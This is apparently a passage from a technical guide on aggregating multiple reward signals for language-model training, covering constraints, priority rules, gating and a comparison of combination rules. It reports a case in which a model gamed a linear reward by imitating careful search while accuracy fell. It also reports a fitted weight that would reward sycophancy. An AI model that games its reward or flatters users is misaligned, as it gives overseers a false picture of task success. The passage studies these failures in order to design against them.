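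The evaluation somewhat favored the method because one evaluator used the same threshold that the method targets. That evaluator counted an answer as helpful if it scored higher than 85% of the starting model's answers, and the helpfulness reference was also set at the 85% level.

The assumption that the judgements are independent can also make a large difference. Suppose a response has a 60% chance of passing each of two tests. If the judgements are independent, it passes both 36% of the time, but if the same people approve on both counts, it passes both 60% of the time. As in an ordinary sum, a weakness shared by two nearly identical components counts twice. Setting the reference value too high makes the transformation nearly linear over the scores the policy can reach, so the combination behaves like a plain sum.

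### Constraints

A developer may be able to state a limit more easily than a weight. Constrained training maximises one objective while keeping the others above thresholds $b_k$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r_1] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_k] \ge b_k \;\text{ for } k = 2, \dots, K.$$

The usual method gives each constraint a non-negative multiplier $\lambda_k$ and trains the policy on

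$$\mathbb{E}[r_1] + \sum_{k \ge 2} \lambda_k\big(\mathbb{E}[r_k] - b_k\big).$$

The thresholds are constants, so for fixed multipliers the Lagrangian is a weighted sum of the rewards, up to a constant. Dividing by $1 + \sum_j \lambda_j$ puts the weights on the simplex. The training loop raises a multiplier while the policy misses the corresponding threshold and lowers it when the policy meets the threshold with a margin. The weights are therefore learned from thresholds that the developer chooses.

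Suppose the objective is the average score of groups 1 and 2, and group 3 must get at least 0.4. The best policy plays A a quarter of the time and B the rest, which gives the first two groups 0.675 each and group 3 exactly 0.4. Moving from A to B lowers the average of the first two groups by 0.3 and raises group 3's score by 0.4, so the multiplier is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and the weight on group 3 is 0.75/1.75, or 0.43. A and B tie at that weight, so the threshold is needed to determine how often to play each.

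A limit such as "no more than one dangerous answer in a thousand" is easier for the public to debate than a weight of 0.3. But a constraint gives no credit for doing better than the threshold, and if no policy can satisfy it, the constraint's multiplier keeps rising until the main objective hardly counts. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* notes that constraint methods need additional parameter tuning. A limit on an average also permits bad answers if they are rare enough, and it works only as well as the reward model that detects them. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) applies constrained optimisation to stored preference data and reports that its method approximates the Pareto frontier on test problems where the frontier is known.

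An agent that chooses one step at a time can meet a threshold but still follow a worse policy than another one available to it. This happens in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where an agent rejects actions that miss a threshold on the first objective, then takes the fastest of those left.

For example, suppose a delivery has two legs and a required success rate of 88%. On either leg, the courier can take a shortcut that fails 10% of the time. The shortcut saves six hours on the first leg and two on the second. The required rate allows only one shortcut. An agent that plans backwards accepts the shortcut on the second leg, since 90% is above the threshold, and then has to take the slow route on the first. It saves two hours, when taking the shortcut on the first leg instead would have saved six at the same risk.

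### Strict priority and gates

Under *strict priority*, also called a lexicographic rule, the second objective matters only when options tie on the first. If group 3 comes first, C beats B because 0.55 is more than 0.50, regardless of the other groups. Scores from a reward model almost never tie exactly, so the lower priorities would have almost no influence. In practice, developers soften the rule with a threshold or a gate.

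A *gate* multiplies the secondary rewards by a measure of success on the main one. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia passages. The original reward was a linear combination of five parts: a correctness score $F$ between 0 and 1 for overlap with the right answer, a bonus for using retrieved text, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed searches.

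By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model had learned to imitate careful research without getting the answers right. Training collapsed around step 1,302, and doubling the permitted response length didn't prevent another collapse.

Verma replaced the sum with

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,a,$$

where $a$ is the total of the four secondary terms. The factor $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for one that is half right and 0.73 for a perfect one. Suppose a wrong answer earns $a = 0.6$ for good manners and a half-right answer earns nothing extra. The plain sum prefers the wrong answer by 0.6 to 0.5, while the gated reward prefers the half-right one by 0.5 to 0.

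A larger weight on correctness would fix this example, but a weighted sum would still give better-looking wrong answers a higher reward than other wrong answers, and on hard questions most answers are wrong. The gate prevents this by rewarding appearance only when the answer is correct, just as a reward for short mathematics solutions can be limited to correct ones.

Verma reports that the exploitation stopped after the change. Later ablations, which removed parts of the design one at a time, make the gate look less decisive. A version without it survived, although its results were worse and declined. A version with a constant gate did worst of the four structural variants. One test of a secondary term ran out of memory, another paused early, and a third had not started. Two evaluations of the same final model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma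 does not resolve the discrepancy. It is clear enough that accuracy fell under the linear reward, but these results don't establish how much the gate helps.

A gate can also stall training at the start, because a model that almost never succeeds at the main task gets rewards close to zero and learns nothing. Verma suggests supervised training first, partial credit, or easier questions at the start. This particular gate also switches off the penalties, so a wrong answer after twenty pointless searches scores the same as a wrong answer after one.

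### A direct comparison

Williams compared seven rules under the same conditions. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged pairs of responses on 12 principles, including factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, and a separate preference model learned each principle. The rules then combined the 12 scores into a reward:

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $\sum_k w_k r_k$, with weights from a logistic regression on human choices |
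| Worst case | The lowest score |
| Soft max-min | An average that gives low scores more weight, using a softmax of $-r_k/T$ |
| Uncertainty-weighted | The average minus a multiple of the variance between scores |
| Lower quantile | The score one third of the way up from the lowest |
| Median | The middle score |
| Nash | The geometric mean |

The study's accuracy test left out the uncertainty-weighted rule. All the rules it included predicted human choices about equally well, and better than a single preference model did. Williams then trained GPT-2-medium with the different rules and asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare the results. Every rule clearly beat the single preference model, but the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise.

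This is good evidence that splitting preferences into components can matter more than how the developer combines them. It is weaker evidence that the combination rule never matters. Max-min is meant to improve the worst-served criterion or group, and the judge gave only one overall verdict on each pair of responses, which may miss that improvement. The comparison of rules also used a small, old model. If most of the principles agreed on most pairs, the rules would rarely have given different results.

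The logistic regression gave a negative weight to avoiding sycophancy, because people had tended to choose the more sycophantic response. Training with that weight would reward flattery, whereas a softmax would have pushed the weight towards zero. Williams suggests setting the weight to zero or a positive number by hand, which slightly lowers accuracy on the recorded choices but may be closer to what people want on reflection.

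Two of the seven rules can lower the combined value when one score improves. With $T = 1$, soft max-min gives scores of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3) combined values of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.14, because the second score's weight shrinks by a larger factor than the score grows. Subtracting the variance can have the same effect. The smooth Tchebycheff formula doesn't have this flaw, so it is a safer way to soften a minimum.

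### Choosing a rule

Before changing the rule, a developer should check whether the change would matter. They can score a few hundred pairs of responses with both the weighted sum and the alternative, then ask people to judge the pairs on which the two rules disagree. If the rules rarely disagree, the weighted sum is the better choice because it is easier to train and explain. If people consistently side with the alternative, that is a reason to switch, and the developer can use those pairs to see what the weighted sum gets wrong.

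| What the developer needs | Rule to try | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Gains on one criterion can make up for losses on another at a steady rate | Weighted sum | Whether people still accept the trade when one score is very low |
| Every answer must be good enough on every criterion | Log-sigmoid sum, applied to each answer | Whether the policy can reach the references, and whether any components overlap |
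| People can state a limit in ordinary terms | Constraint | Whether any policy can meet it, and how many bad answers the limit allows |
| No group may fall far behind | Power mean with a moderate $p$, or max-min if the worst-off group has absolute priority | Whether every group's reward is accurate and has a comparable zero and unit |
| Groups have a clear zero but no common unit | Product | Whether scores near zero are reliable |
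| Secondary qualities are worthless without success at the main task | Gate | Whether the policy already succeeds often enough to learn |
| The weights must single out a point on a flat frontier | Smooth Tchebycheff, or a weighted sum with a KL penalty | Whether the estimates of the best attainable scores are sound |

Rules can also be combined. For the ibuprofen assistant, a sensible design would constrain dangerous answers, because people can state a limit for them, and use fitted softmax weights for helpfulness and brevity, because a steady trade-off between them is reasonable.
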